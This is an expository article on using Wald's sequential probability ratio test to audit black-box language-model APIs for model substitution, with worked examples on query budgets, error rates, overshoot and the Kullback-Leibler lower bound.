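# Sequential Probability Ratio Tests for Black-Box Model Queries: Query Budgets, Information per Reply and the Kullback-Leibler Bound

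## Two hypotheses about a model and a stream of replies

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a statistical procedure for deciding between two hypotheses when observations arrive one at a time. After each observation, the tester either accepts one of the hypotheses or takes another observation. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the test in 1943 for wartime quality control. It is the best-known method of sequential analysis, the branch of statistics in which the number of observations depends on their results. Questions about language models often have this form. Someone sends prompts, pays for each one, reads the replies, and wants to know how many replies it takes to choose between two hypotheses about the system that produced them.

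### Black-box access

Most users of a commercial language model have only black-box access to it. They send a prompt through a web page or an application programming interface (API) and receive text. They cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the machines that run it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined what these users can do to check that a provider serves the model it advertises.

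Along with the text, some APIs return the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token of the reply (a word or a piece of one), and sometimes the same figure for the most likely alternatives. Of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, seven offered these log probabilities. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, three others for the top five, and Together.ai and Cohere for a single token. Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock and Nebius AI returned none. Auditors cannot count on this access lasting, since several large providers removed or restricted one API setting after researchers showed how to use it to reconstruct a model's full output distribution.

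Language models usually choose each token at random, according to probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce different replies. An auditor can therefore learn little from a single reply, but can learn about the distribution of replies, which is how often each possible reply occurs when the prompt stays the same.

In the simplest case, an auditor sends one prompt repeatedly in fresh sessions, the replies are independent, and there are two candidate distributions for a reply. The null hypothesis, P0, is the default, for example that the replies come from the advertised model. The alternative, P1, might be that they come from one particular cheaper model. Each of these is a simple hypothesis, meaning that it specifies a single distribution. In practice, an auditor can know P0 by running an openly available model on their own hardware or by querying a provider they trust. P1 is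 often much vaguer. For Cai and colleagues, the alternative is only that the provider's replies differ from the advertised model's on some prompt. Countless distributions fit that description, so it is a composite hypothesis. The exact theory and the two examples used from here on start with two simple hypotheses.

In Example A, the reply is "yes" with probability 0.9 under P1 and 0.1 under P0. In Example B, the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. "Yes" can stand for any outcome that a reader can mark as present or absent in the reply, such as a refusal, a correct answer or an approved loan application.

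### Two error rates

An auditor can make two kinds of error. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability of accepting P1 when P0 is true, and the miss rate, β, is the probability of accepting P0 when P1 is true. Textbooks call these the type I and type II error rates. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces Wald's explanation of both rates as long-run proportions. For example, an auditor who tests 1,000 honest providers with α at 5% will accuse about 50 of them.

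The probability that a given accusation is false differs from α because it also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose one provider in a hundred substitutes a model and both error rates are 5%. Then 0.95% of all audits end in a correct accusation and 4.95% in a false one, so about five accusations in six are false.

With a fixed number of queries, lowering either α or β raises the other. In Example B with 100 queries, if the auditor accepts P1 only when at least 59 replies are "yes", the false-alarm rate is a little over 4% but the miss rate is about 38%. Lowering the threshold to 55 reduces the miss rate to around 13% but raises the false-alarm rate above 18%. No threshold makes both rates small, because 100 replies do not provide enough evidence.

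### Evidence from one reply

The likelihood ratio of a reply is its probability under P1 divided by its probability under P0. In Example A a "yes" has the ratio 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a "no" has the ratio 1/9. For independent replies the ratios multiply, so "yes, yes, no" gives 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 9. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed before the Second World War that, for a given number of observations and a given false-alarm rate, the test with the lowest miss rate accepts P1 when the likelihood ratio of the whole sample is large enough. In both examples this test amounts to counting the "yes" replies.

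Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each reply adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total. This term is positive if the reply is more probable under P1 and negative if it is more probable under P0. In Example A each "yes" adds ln 9 = 2.197 and each "no" subtracts the same amount. In Example B each "yes" adds ln 1.2 = 0.182 and each "no" subtracts 0.223.

How fast the total grows on average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. When P1 is true, the average log-likelihood ratio of one reply is

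D(P1‖P0) = Σ P1(x) ln [P1(x) / P0(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible replies x. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kullback Leibler information*, gives the general form, with an integral in place of the sum. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a yes-or-no reply the sum has just two terms, and the usual shorthand is

kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)],

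with a as the true probability of "yes" and b as its probability under the rival hypothesis. Example A gives kl(0.9, 0.1) = 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 0.8 ln 9, or 1.758. Example B gives kl(0.6, 0.5) = 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.0201.

The order of the two distributions matters. When P0 is true, the running total drifts downwards at an average rate of D(P0‖P1) per reply. Example A is symmetric, so its downward and upward rates are equal. In Example B the downward rate is slightly larger, at 0.0204.

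These figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" under P1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "yes" under P0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Log-likelihood ratio of a "yes" (nats) | +2.197 | +0.182 |
| Log-likelihood ratio of a "no" (nats) | −2.197 | −0.223 |
| KL divergence when P1 is true | 1.758 nats (2.536 bits) | 0.0201 nats (0.029 bits) |
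| KL divergence when P0 is true | 1.758 nats (2.536 bits) | 0.0204 nats (0.029 bits) |

The 2.536 bits in Example A are a KL divergence, which measures the average weight of evidence. This can exceed one bit because evidence can continue to accumulate long after the answer is no longer in doubt. Mutual information measures the reduction in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and it cannot exceed one bit because a question with two possible answers holds at most one bit of uncertainty.

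By this measure, a reply in Example A provides 87 times as much information as a reply in Example B. Suppose that P1 is true and that ten replies fall exactly in proportion. In Example A, nine "yes" and one "no" bring the likelihood ratio to 9⁸, about 43 million. In Example B, six "yes" and four "no" bring it to 1.22, which barely favors P1. Chance also matters more in Example B. Each reply moves the log-likelihood ratio up or down by about 0.2 nats, but the average movement is only 0.02. It takes roughly 100 replies for the accumulated drift to match a typical random fluctuation.

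### A fixed number of queries

Auditors conventionally choose the number of queries beforehand. In Example A, three queries and a majority vote are enough to keep both error rates at or below 5%, because the chance of two or more misleading replies out of three is 2.8%.

Example B needs many more. The number of "yes" replies in a large sample roughly follows a normal distribution, and the auditor wants a cut-off that lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean under P0 and 1.645 below the mean under P1, since a normal variable strays that far in a given direction 5% of the time. Solving for the number of queries n gives

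n = [1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 265.

The auditor sends 265 prompts and accepts P1 if at least 146 replies are "yes". Small differences take many prompts to detect because the gap is squared in the denominator. If P1 were 0.55 instead of 0.6, the auditor would need about 1,080 prompts.

Suppose that after 100 queries the auditor has seen 70 "yes" replies. These replies are already more than 400 times as probable under P1 as under P0, yet the plan calls for another 165 queries. Stopping there seems sensible, but the stopping rule must account in advance for every time the auditor checks the results. If the auditor ran the ordinary 5% test after every reply and stopped at the first significant result, each check would add another chance of a false alarm. With no limit on the number of checks, this procedure is certain to reject P0 eventually, even if P0 is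 true.

### Where the idea came from

Captain Garret L. Schuyler, a naval officer, raised the same complaint about waste during the Second World War. The Statistical Research Group at Columbia University did applied work for the American military. W. Allen Wallis was its director of research, and the economist Milton Friedman was a member. The group had to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and scoring each pair 1 or 0, which gives a stream of yes-or-no observations like Example B. In Friedman's account, which QuantEcon quotes, the standard advice was to fix a number of firings, say 1,000, and to call one design superior if it won more than 53% of them. Schuyler objected that an experienced ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that the rest were pointless.

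Wallis and Friedman thought this idea might have merit. A test that was slightly inefficient when run to its full length could still be more efficient overall if it had a good chance of ending early. Friedman was fairly confident that they could work it out, but Wallis feared that the mathematics might be beyond them, and they decided to take the problem to Wald. Wallis later described what followed in a memoir excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020). Wald was unenthusiastic at the first meeting. The next day he telephoned to say that the idea was logical, but that sequential tests would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he called again to say that such tests exist and are more powerful, and that he had found how to construct them.

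Wald set out the theory in a report for the military in September 1943. He published it in June 1945 as a long article, *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, and the book *Sequential Analysis* followed in 1947. George Barnard was working on related questions in England, but a biography from the University of St Andrews credits Wald with the first general mathematical solution. Wald also used KL divergence before Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published their paper on it in 1951. The information theorist Imre Csiszár writes in *Stochastics* that Wald was the first to make essential use of the quantity.

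### Stopping times and what they save

Wald defined a sequential test as a rule for deciding, after every observation, whether to accept the null hypothesis, reject it, or continue. The number of observations, N, is then random. It is also a stopping time, meaning that the decision to stop after a given reply depends only on the replies received up to that point. For example, "stop at the third yes" defines a stopping time, but "stop just before the first no" does not, because following it requires seeing the next reply. Since N varies from run to run, the natural measure of how many queries a sequential test needs is the average of N, called the expected query count.

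Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how much Wald's test saves over the best test with a fixed sample size. They worked with Brownian motion, a continuous random path that approximates a running total when each observation changes it only slightly. With both error rates at 5%, the sequential test needs 51% fewer observations on average. The saving grows as the permitted error rates fall, from 36% when they are close to 50% towards a limit of 75%. It approaches that limit very slowly, and even a 70% saving requires error rates of about two in ten million.

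These percentages hold when the two error rates are equal. If both are very small but one is far smaller than the other, the saving can be close to zero under the hypothesis where the test runs longer. An auditor who insists on almost no false alarms but tolerates somewhat more misses should therefore not assume that the query count will halve.

The Brownian approximation suits Example B, where each reply moves the total by only about 0.2 nats, better than Example A, where each reply moves it by 2.2 nats. In Example B, the 51% saving reduces 265 queries to an average of about 130. Some runs will still take more than 265, so a customer with a hard limit on queries has to decide beforehand what to conclude if a run reaches the limit before the test ends.

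## How the sequential probability ratio test runs and how long it takes

After every reply, the sequential probability ratio test compares the running total of log-likelihood ratios with two thresholds. The auditor sets these thresholds before the first query, using only the two target error rates, and the replies determine how long the test lasts.

### The procedure

Write Sₙ for the total after n replies, U for the upper threshold and L for the lower one. The total starts at zero, with U above it and L below. After each reply the auditor updates the total and takes one of three actions:

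- stop and accept P1, if Sₙ is at or above U;
- stop and accept P0, if Sₙ is at or below L;
- send the prompt again, if Sₙ is between the two.

Wald's thresholds are

U = ln[(1 − β)/α] and L = ln[β/(1 − α)].

The stopping thresholds for the log-likelihood ratio are ±ln 19 = ±2.944 when both error rates are 5%, and ±ln 99 = ±4.595 when both are 1%.

In Example A, each reply moves the total by 2.197. If the auditor uses the 1% thresholds and the replies are "yes, yes, no, yes, yes", the total goes to 2.197, 4.394, 2.197, 4.394 and 6.592, and the auditor accepts P1 after the fifth reply. A lead of two replies puts the total at 4.394, just short of the 4.595 threshold, so the test always ends when one answer leads the other by three, and the auditor only needs to count the "yes" and "no" replies.

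Example B takes longer because its steps are small. At 5% error rates, even if every reply is "yes", the auditor needs 17 replies to accept P1, and if every reply is "no", they need 14 to accept P0.

### Where the thresholds come from

Consider every sequence of replies that ends with the auditor accepting P1. At the end of each one the total is at least U, so the sequence is at least e^U times as probable under P1 as under P0. The same must hold for the sum over all these sequences. Under P1 their probabilities add up to the chance of accepting P1 correctly, and under P0 they add up to the chance of a false alarm. With α′ and β′ for the error rates that the test really has, as distinct from the targets α and β, this gives

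1 − β′ ≥ e^U α′.

The same argument for the sequences that end in accepting P0 gives

β′ ≤ e^L (1 − α′).

Both inequalities are exact. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential probability ratio test*, they hold even when the observations are dependent, although the likelihood ratio may then be harder to compute.

Wald's two formulas are approximations that assume the total lands exactly on a threshold when the test stops. Under that assumption the inequalities become equations, and solving them with the target rates in place of α′ and β′ gives the formulas. In most tests the last reply takes the total past the threshold. Statisticians call the excess overshoot, and it makes the real error rates differ from the targets.

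With Wald's thresholds, the two inequalities still imply that α′ is at most α/(1 − β), β′ is at most β/(1 − α), and α′ + β′ is at most α + β. At most one of the two real error rates can therefore exceed its target. If both targets are 5%, neither real rate can exceed 5.26%. With a 5% false-alarm target and a 20% miss target, the real false-alarm rate could in principle reach 6.25%.

Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, recommend against treating the usual thresholds as a guarantee of the error rates, and note that two R packages use these thresholds. The lack of a guarantee may matter to an auditor who intends to accuse a provider in public. The thresholds ln(1/α) and ln β do keep both error rates at or below their targets. In Example B, with both targets at 5%, these thresholds are 2.996 and −2.996, and they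 raise the average number of queries by about three.

### Wald's identity

The expected query count follows from a theorem known as Wald's identity. For independent replies with the same distribution, and a stopping time N with a finite average,

E[S_N] = E[N] × E[Z],

where Z is the log-likelihood ratio of one reply and E denotes an average. The average final total equals the average number of replies times the average contribution of a reply. For a fixed N this is obvious. For a sequential test it is less so, because the test tends to stop just after replies that pushed the total outwards, and one might expect these to bias the sum. The proof has four steps.

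1. The final total is the sum of Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on, up to the last query that the auditor sends.
2. The auditor decides whether to send query j after seeing only replies 1 to j − 1. Reply j is independent of those, so its average log-likelihood ratio is E[Z] whether or not the earlier replies were favorable.
3. Query j therefore contributes E[Z] × P(N ≥ j) to the average total, where P(N ≥ j) is the probability that the auditor sends it at all.
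4. The probabilities P(N ≥ 1), P(N ≥ 2), P(N ≥ 3) and so on add up to E[N], because a run of length k counts once in each of the first k terms.

The last step requires N to have a finite average. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove that it does. For some number m, any block of m replies has a fixed positive chance of moving the total by more than the distance between the thresholds, which ends the test wherever the total stood before. So the probability that a run lasts beyond k such blocks shrinks geometrically with k.

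Step 2 fails for stopping rules that depend on future replies, such as "stop just before the first no". In Example A under P1, that rule collects nine replies on average, all of them "yes", so their total averages 9 × 2.197 = 19.8, whereas the identity would give 9 × 1.758 = 15.8.

### The expected query count

When P1 is true, E[Z] is D(P1‖P0), the per-query divergence. The average final total is easy to work out if overshoot is negligible: the test ends at U with probability 1 − β and at L with probability β. Dividing one by the other gives

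E₁[N] ≈ [(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α))] / D(P1‖P0).

The numerator is itself a KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables, kl(1 − β, α). When P0 is true, the count is

E₀[N] ≈ kl(α, 1 − β) / D(P0‖P1).

For small error rates, kl(1 − β, α) is close to ln(1/α) and kl(α, 1 − β) is close to ln(1/β). The length of the test therefore depends mostly on the false-alarm rate when P1 is true and on the miss rate when P0 is true. If the auditor in Example B allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 5%, the test takes about 316 queries on average when the provider is cheating and about 146 when it is honest. Lowering the false-alarm rate adds few queries to the audits of honest providers.

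Some auditors don't need the test to accept P0 and can drop the lower threshold. Bibaut, Kallus and Lindon (2022), in *Near-Optimal, Near-Calibrated, Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations*, give the expected number of queries for this one-sided test as approximately ln(1/α) divided by the KL divergence, or about 149 queries in Example B at α = 5%. The test always accepts P1 eventually if P1 is true, but it usually never stops if P0 is true.

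The error rates and expected query count can be calculated exactly for Example A. With the 1% thresholds, the test ends when one hypothesis leads by three replies, where the likelihood ratio is exactly 9³ = 729 or 1/729. Setting the thresholds at those values turns the derivation's inequalities into equations, so 1 − β′ = 729 α′. By symmetry, both error rates are 1/730, or 0.14%. The average final lead for the true hypothesis is 3 × 729/730 − 3 × 1/730 = 2.992 replies. Each reply adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to that lead on average, so the expected query count is 2.992/0.8 = 3.74.

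A majority vote needs five queries to bring both error rates below 1%, and nine to bring them below 1/730. Stopping the sequential test at a lead of two would take 2.44 queries on average, but the error rate would be 1/82, or 1.2%, slightly above the 1% target.

For Example B at 5%, the average final total is 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944 = 2.650. Dividing by 0.0201 gives about 132 queries when P1 is true, and dividing by 0.0204 gives about 130 when P0 is true. The fixed plan takes 265. The table adds stricter targets and the case where the true "yes" rate is 0.55, halfway between the two hypotheses. All the sequential figures ignore overshoot.

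| Example B: target for both error rates | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | ±2.944 | ±4.595 | ±6.907 |
| Average queries, "yes" rate 0.6 (P1) | 132 | 224 | 342 |
| Average queries, "yes" rate 0.5 (P0) | 130 | 221 | 338 |
| Average queries, "yes" rate 0.55 | 213 | 519 | 1,172 |
| Fixed number of queries (normal approximation) | 265 | 530 | 936 |

At 0.1% the saving under either hypothesis is about 63%, close to the 64% that Doerks and colleagues calculated for Brownian motion. The fixed-sample figures are slightly too low. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021) used the exact binomial distribution in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* and found that the fixed plan needs 268, 535 and 944 queries. Their example tests a rate of 0.4 against 0.5, which is Example B with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

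### Overshoot

Example A shows how large overshoot can be when each reply is informative. Wald's formula with the 1% targets gives an average of 2.56 queries, but the real average is 3.74, or 46% more. The extra queries lower the error rate to 0.14%, below the 1% target, because the test stops at a log-likelihood ratio of 6.592 instead of 4.595.

The formula is much more accurate when it uses a test's actual error rates instead of its target rates. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) checked this on a metric from the Hillstrom marketing experiment. The average length of Wald's test was 2.2% to 13.8% above the formula's value at the target error rates, but only 0.10% to 0.79% above its value at the actual rates, which is also a lower bound for every other test. Almost all of the apparent excess arose because the test's actual error rates were lower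 than its targets.

An auditor can move the thresholds inwards to get exactly the error rate they asked for. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) works through a one-sided test on exponentially distributed waiting times, where the overshoot has a simple exact distribution. Stopping when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 is meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5% but gives 4%. Stopping at 16 gives exactly 5% and reduces the average number of observations from 120.9 to 112.5.

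In Example B the correction is small. The thresholds that Novikov and colleagues computed for true error rates of 5% are about 2.86 and −2.85, while Wald's formula gives 2.944 and −2.944. An auditor who uses Wald's values will have error rates of about 4.6% and will send about five more queries than the formula predicts.

For yes-or-no replies, a short program can find the exact thresholds. Richer replies can make that calculation impractical, and Fischer and Ramdas offer a correction for those cases. Their method uses the fact that, under P0, the expected likelihood ratio after the next reply equals the current one. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The test stops once the ratio reaches 1/α, so any amount above that is surplus.

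Before each reply, the method therefore caps the ratio that the reply could produce at 1/α. The cap lowers the expected ratio under P0, so the method can multiply the possible new values by a factor above one that restores the original expectation. Ville's inequality still applies to the boosted ratio, which reaches 1/α no later than the original ratio would.

In Example A with α = 1% and no lower threshold, the ratio is 81 after two "yes" replies, and the test accepts P1 at 100. A third "yes" would raise the ratio to 729, which boosting caps at 100. "Yes" has probability 0.1 under P0, so it contributes 10 to the expectation. A "no", which has probability 0.9, would take the ratio back to 9 in the ordinary test. Boosting can instead give it any value v for which 10 + 0.9v is at most 81, and the largest is about 78.9. The boosted test therefore accepts P1 after "yes, yes, no, yes", whereas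 the ordinary test would require another "yes".

In simulations of the one-sided test with normally distributed data and α = 5%, Fischer and Ramdas found that boosting saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the observations, with the largest savings where each observation was most informative. Their two-sided version also boosts a second test, which uses the inverted likelihood ratio. It keeps both error rates at or below their targets, and in their simulations it needed fewer observations than the test with Wald's approximate thresholds. They do not claim that it is optimal, and they recommend the ordinary test with exact thresholds when those can be computed.

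### The Wald-Wolfowitz theorem

Wald and the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that any test whose two error rates are no higher than those of an SPRT needs at least as many observations on average, both when P0 is true and when P1 is true. The MIT notes call this unexpectedly strong, since one might have thought that a test could become shorter under one hypothesis by becoming longer under the other.

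A standard proof assigns a penalty to each query and each kind of error, and a prior probability to each hypothesis. The odds between the hypotheses then depend only on the likelihood ratio so far. Penalties for past queries can't be undone, so an auditor with the same odds faces the same choice after 10 queries as after 1,000. The rule with the lowest expected total penalty is therefore to stop when the odds leave a fixed interval, which is an SPRT. For any SPRT and any prior, some set of penalties makes that SPRT the best rule. Another test with no higher error rates therefore cannot have a lower average query count under any weighting of P0 and P1. Putting nearly all the weight on one hypothesis, and then on the other, proves both halves of the theorem.

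The theorem requires both hypotheses to be simple and the replies to be independent with the same distribution. The original statement also requires the rival test's expected number of queries to exist. The theorem compares tests at the SPRT's actual error rates, so an SPRT with Wald's approximate thresholds is optimal for those rates but not necessarily for the target rates. It compares only tests that observe the same kind of reply, so a different prompt might still produce more informative replies. The result applies only to the average number of queries, and only when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true.

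### Averages and caps

A test that takes 132 queries on average will take more on some runs, so a budget of 132 will not always be enough. In Example A, the test ends at the third reply with probability 73%, and each further pair of replies ends 73% of the runs still in progress. About 7% of runs therefore need more than five queries, and 2% need more than seven.

The spread in Example B is wider in absolute terms. If we treat the running total as Brownian motion and again ignore overshoot, half of the runs at 5% end within about 105 queries. About 9% take more than the 265 queries of the fixed plan, and 1% take more than about 470, with no upper limit on the length of a run.

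An auditor with a limited budget has to truncate the test, which changes its error rates. If the limit in Example B is 265 queries and the auditor accepts whichever hypothesis the total favors at that point, both error rates rise from 5% to just under 7%, and the average number of queries falls to about 123. Raising the limit to 400 lowers the error rates to about 5.4%.

The auditor may prefer to favor the provider by accepting P0 whenever a run reaches the limit. This cannot add false alarms, because every false alarm in the truncated test would also occur in the full one. With a limit of 265, the false-alarm rate falls to about 4.5%, but the miss rate rises to about 13.5%. Declaring these runs inconclusive instead keeps both error rates at about 4.5% but leaves about one audit in eleven without a verdict.

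Overshoot and truncation can partly offset other errors in a test. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), a proposal for online experiments, gives an exact formula for the false-alarm rate of a test that has a final look at the data and a score that only approximates the log-likelihood ratio. With targets of 5% for false alarms and 20% for misses, the upper threshold is ln 16. The actual false-alarm rate is then one sixteenth of the product of two terms, so it stays within 5% if the product is at most 0.80. Truncation affects the first term, which is the probability of accepting P1 after reweighting every possible path by its exact likelihood ratio. The second term is an average correction, which overshoot lowers and an inflated score raises.

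### When the truth lies between the hypotheses

A provider that sends half of its requests to the cheaper model matches neither hypothesis. In Example B, it would reply "yes" with probability 0.55. Each "yes" adds 0.182 to the total and each "no" subtracts 0.223, so the average change per reply is almost zero, and the total reaches a threshold only through random fluctuation.

When the average step is zero, Wald's identity reduces to 0 = 0 and can't give the expected number of queries. A companion identity can, because it sets the average squared total at the end equal to the average squared step times the expected number of steps. With 5% error rates, the squared total is 2.944² = 8.67 and the average squared step is 0.0407, so the test takes about 213 queries on average. That is 60% more than under either hypothesis but still fewer than the 265 that a fixed-sample test needs.

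At 0.1% the average is 6.907²/0.0407, or about 1,170 queries, more than the fixed plan's 936. The average grows with the square of the distance to the thresholds when there is no drift, but only in proportion to that distance when there is. These figures also ignore overshoot. Novikov and colleagues used exact calculations and thresholds adjusted for overshoot, and found worst-case averages of 213.16 and 1,172.59.

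Some runs take much longer than average. At a true rate of about 0.55, one run in a hundred takes more than 835 queries with 5% error rates, and more than 4,605 with 0.1% error rates. Novikov and colleagues describe this as catastrophic for the SPRT. The test also accepts each hypothesis about half the time, since the evidence favors neither.

If the true rate is a little below 0.55, the total drifts down and the test usually accepts P0. Bibaut and colleagues state more generally that a one-sided test may never accept P1 if the true distribution is closer to P0 than to P1 in KL divergence, even when P0 is false. An auditor who chooses P1 to represent full substitution may therefore clear a provider that substitutes on a smaller share of requests.

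In the 1950s the statisticians Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test keeps the worst-case average as low as possible for given error rates under P0 and P1. Novikov and colleagues computed the answer for yes-or-no observations. In Example B their test reduces the worst-case average from 213 to 189 queries at 5% error rates, and from 1,173 to 726 at 0.1%. It also never takes more than 744 queries at 5%, or 1,558 at 0.1%. When either hypothesis is true, it takes longer on average than the sequential probability ratio test, as the Wald-Wolfowitz theorem requires. For auditors who must commit to a budget in advance, that drawback seems worth accepting at strict error rates, but less clearly so at 5%.

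A simpler test by Gary Lorden comes close to this optimum. It runs two one-sided tests at the same time, both with the same intermediate value as the alternative. In Example B, one would test 0.5 against 0.55 and the other 0.6 against 0.55. The auditor accepts P1 if the evidence rules out 0.5 first and P0 if it rules out 0.6 first. In an example with normally distributed data, *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) found that Lorden's test needed an average of 31.3 observations at the intermediate value, compared with an optimum of 31.0.

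All of these tests assume independent replies with a constant "yes" rate. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (Fauss, Poor and Zoubir, 2026) drops that assumption and requires the average length to stay below a limit for every possible distribution of the whole sequence. A deterministic stopping rule must therefore stay within the limit on every sequence, and the best such rule is a test with a fixed number of queries. A randomized rule can stop some runs early and use the saved queries on others, with odds that depend on the current likelihood ratio and the remaining allowance. Fauss and colleagues show that this can achieve lower error rates than a truncated SPRT or a fixed sample with the same limit on average length. Because the limit applies to the average over the random choices, an individual audit can still exceed it.

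## Why no test needs fewer queries on average: the Kullback-Leibler bound

The Wald-Wolfowitz theorem ranks tests by their average length but does not give that length as a number. A second argument, which also goes back to Wald, does. Every sequential test with false-alarm rate α and miss rate β satisfies

E₁[N] × D(P1‖P0) ≥ kl(1 − β, α)

when P1 is true, and

E₀[N] × D(P0‖P1) ≥ kl(α, 1 − β)

when P0 is true. Dividing by the per-query divergence gives a minimum for the average number of queries.

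The same expressions approximate the average number of queries in Wald's test when overshoot is negligible. As lower bounds, they hold without approximation for every stopping rule, including fixed sample sizes, thresholds that change over time and randomized rules. In Example B with 5% error rates, no test can average fewer than 131.6 queries when P1 is true or 129.8 when P0 is true.

### From the history to the verdict

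The history is the list of replies the auditor has received when the test stops. The proof compares how much the distribution of the history differs between the two hypotheses with how much the distribution of the verdict differs between them.

1. The log-likelihood ratio of the whole history is the final total, S_N. Its average under P1 is the KL divergence between the two distributions of the history. By Wald's identity, this average equals E₁[N] × D(P1‖P0).
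2. The test turns the history into a verdict. It accepts P1 with probability 1 − β if P1 is true and with probability α if P0 is true, so the divergence between the two distributions of the verdict is kl(1 − β, α).
3. Replacing the history with the verdict discards information and cannot increase the divergence. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.

The third step has a short proof by a change of measure, which computes a probability under P0 from an average under P1. Weighting each run that accepts P1 by e^(−S_N) converts its probability under P1 into its probability under P0, so the average of e^(−S_N) over these runs under P1 is α/(1 − β). Because the exponential function is convex, this average is at least e raised to minus the average total S_N, so the average total over these runs is at least ln[(1 − β)/α]. By the same reasoning, the average total over the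 runs that accept P0 is at least ln[β/(1 − α)]. Under P1 these two groups have probabilities 1 − β and β, so the average total over all runs is at least the weighted sum of the two logarithms, which is kl(1 − β, α).

The proof uses the test's actual error rates. An auditor who knows only that these are at most α and β can still put α and β into the bound, as long as α + β is at most 1, because lower error rates make the right-hand side larger.

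Auditors often use more than one prompt, and may choose the next one based on earlier replies. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* states the first step in a form that covers this case. The divergence of the history is a sum over prompts. Each prompt contributes its per-query divergence times the expected number of times the auditor sends it. Switching between prompts therefore cannot reduce the average number of queries below the bound for the single most informative prompt. *DP-SPRT* (2025) also uses data processing and Wald's identity, but for tests that must protect the privacy of the data, and derives a further lower bound from the privacy requirement.

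### When a test meets the bound exactly

In Example A, the test that stops at a lead of three replies has error rates of 1/730 and takes 3.74 queries on average. For those error rates, kl(729/730, 1/730) is 6.574 nats. Dividing this by 1.758 nats per query gives a lower bound of 3.74 queries, which equals the test's average.

The reason is that the verdict contains all the evidence in the history. "Yes, yes, yes" is 729 times as probable under P1 as under P0, and so is "yes, no, yes, yes, yes", since one "yes" cancels the "no". Every run that accepts P1 ends at this ratio. Someone who knows the verdict would learn nothing more about the hypotheses from the replies, so the reduction in step 3 loses no information. This happens whenever each reply moves the total up or down by the same fixed amount, as it does for two "yes" rates symmetric around one half.

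Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*, prove a related result for such pairs without using divergence. They draw a grid with the number of heads on one axis and tails on the other, and color each cell by whether a test stops there and what it concludes. They take any test and first recolor its stopping cells to match the more frequent outcome. Second, far out on the grid, where runs rarely arrive, they replace the test with the rule that stops at a fixed lead. Third, they extend that rule back towards the origin one level at a time. The first and third changes never raise a weighted sum of error rates and expected tosses, and the second can be made to raise it by an arbitrarily small amount. Stopping at a fixed lead is therefore the best rule for every weighting.

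Their result also shows where no test can reach the KL bound. At error rates of exactly 1%, the bound for Example A is 2.56 queries. A lead of two gives errors of 1.2% and a lead of three gives 0.14%, and no fixed lead gives a rate in between. An auditor can reach 1% by choosing the lead at random before the first query, using two about 80% of the time and three otherwise. This takes 2.70 queries on average. Since fixed leads are optimal for every weighting, no test with 1% error rates can use fewer queries on average over the two hypotheses, so the gap of 0.14 queries between 2.70 and the bound cannot be closed.

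In Example B the final total varies a little from run to run, because a "yes" adds 0.182 and a "no" subtracts 0.223. The overshoot at the upper threshold is always less than 0.182 nats, which limits the loss in step 3 to about 0.004 nats, or a fifth of a query. So the KL argument alone proves that when P1 is true, no test with the same error rates can improve on Wald's average by more than a fifth of a query. The proof by Wald and Wolfowitz is needed to show that no such test uses fewer queries on average.

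### Why the order of the hypotheses matters

Suppose an auditor looks for some behavior that occurs in 10% of replies under P1 and 1% under P0. The two divergences are

kl(0.10, 0.01) = 0.1 ln 10 + 0.9 ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.1445 nats,

kl(0.01, 0.10) = 0.01 ln 0.1 + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) = 0.0713 nats.

With 5% error rates, both numerators are 2.650 nats. The test therefore needs at least 18 queries on average when the higher rate is true, and at least 37 when the lower rate is true.

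Each occurrence of the behavior adds 2.303 nats to the total, and each reply without it subtracts only 0.095. If the higher rate is true, the behavior occurs about once in ten replies, and two occurrences close together are enough to end the test in its favor. If the lower rate is true, the auditor has to rely on replies without the behavior. With Wald's thresholds at ±2.944, accepting the lower rate takes 31 such replies in a row, and more if the behavior occurs once.

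Most audits of honest providers will be of the second kind. An auditor who budgets from the divergence under P1 will then plan for about half the queries needed, even though both calculations use the same pair of rates and the same error targets.
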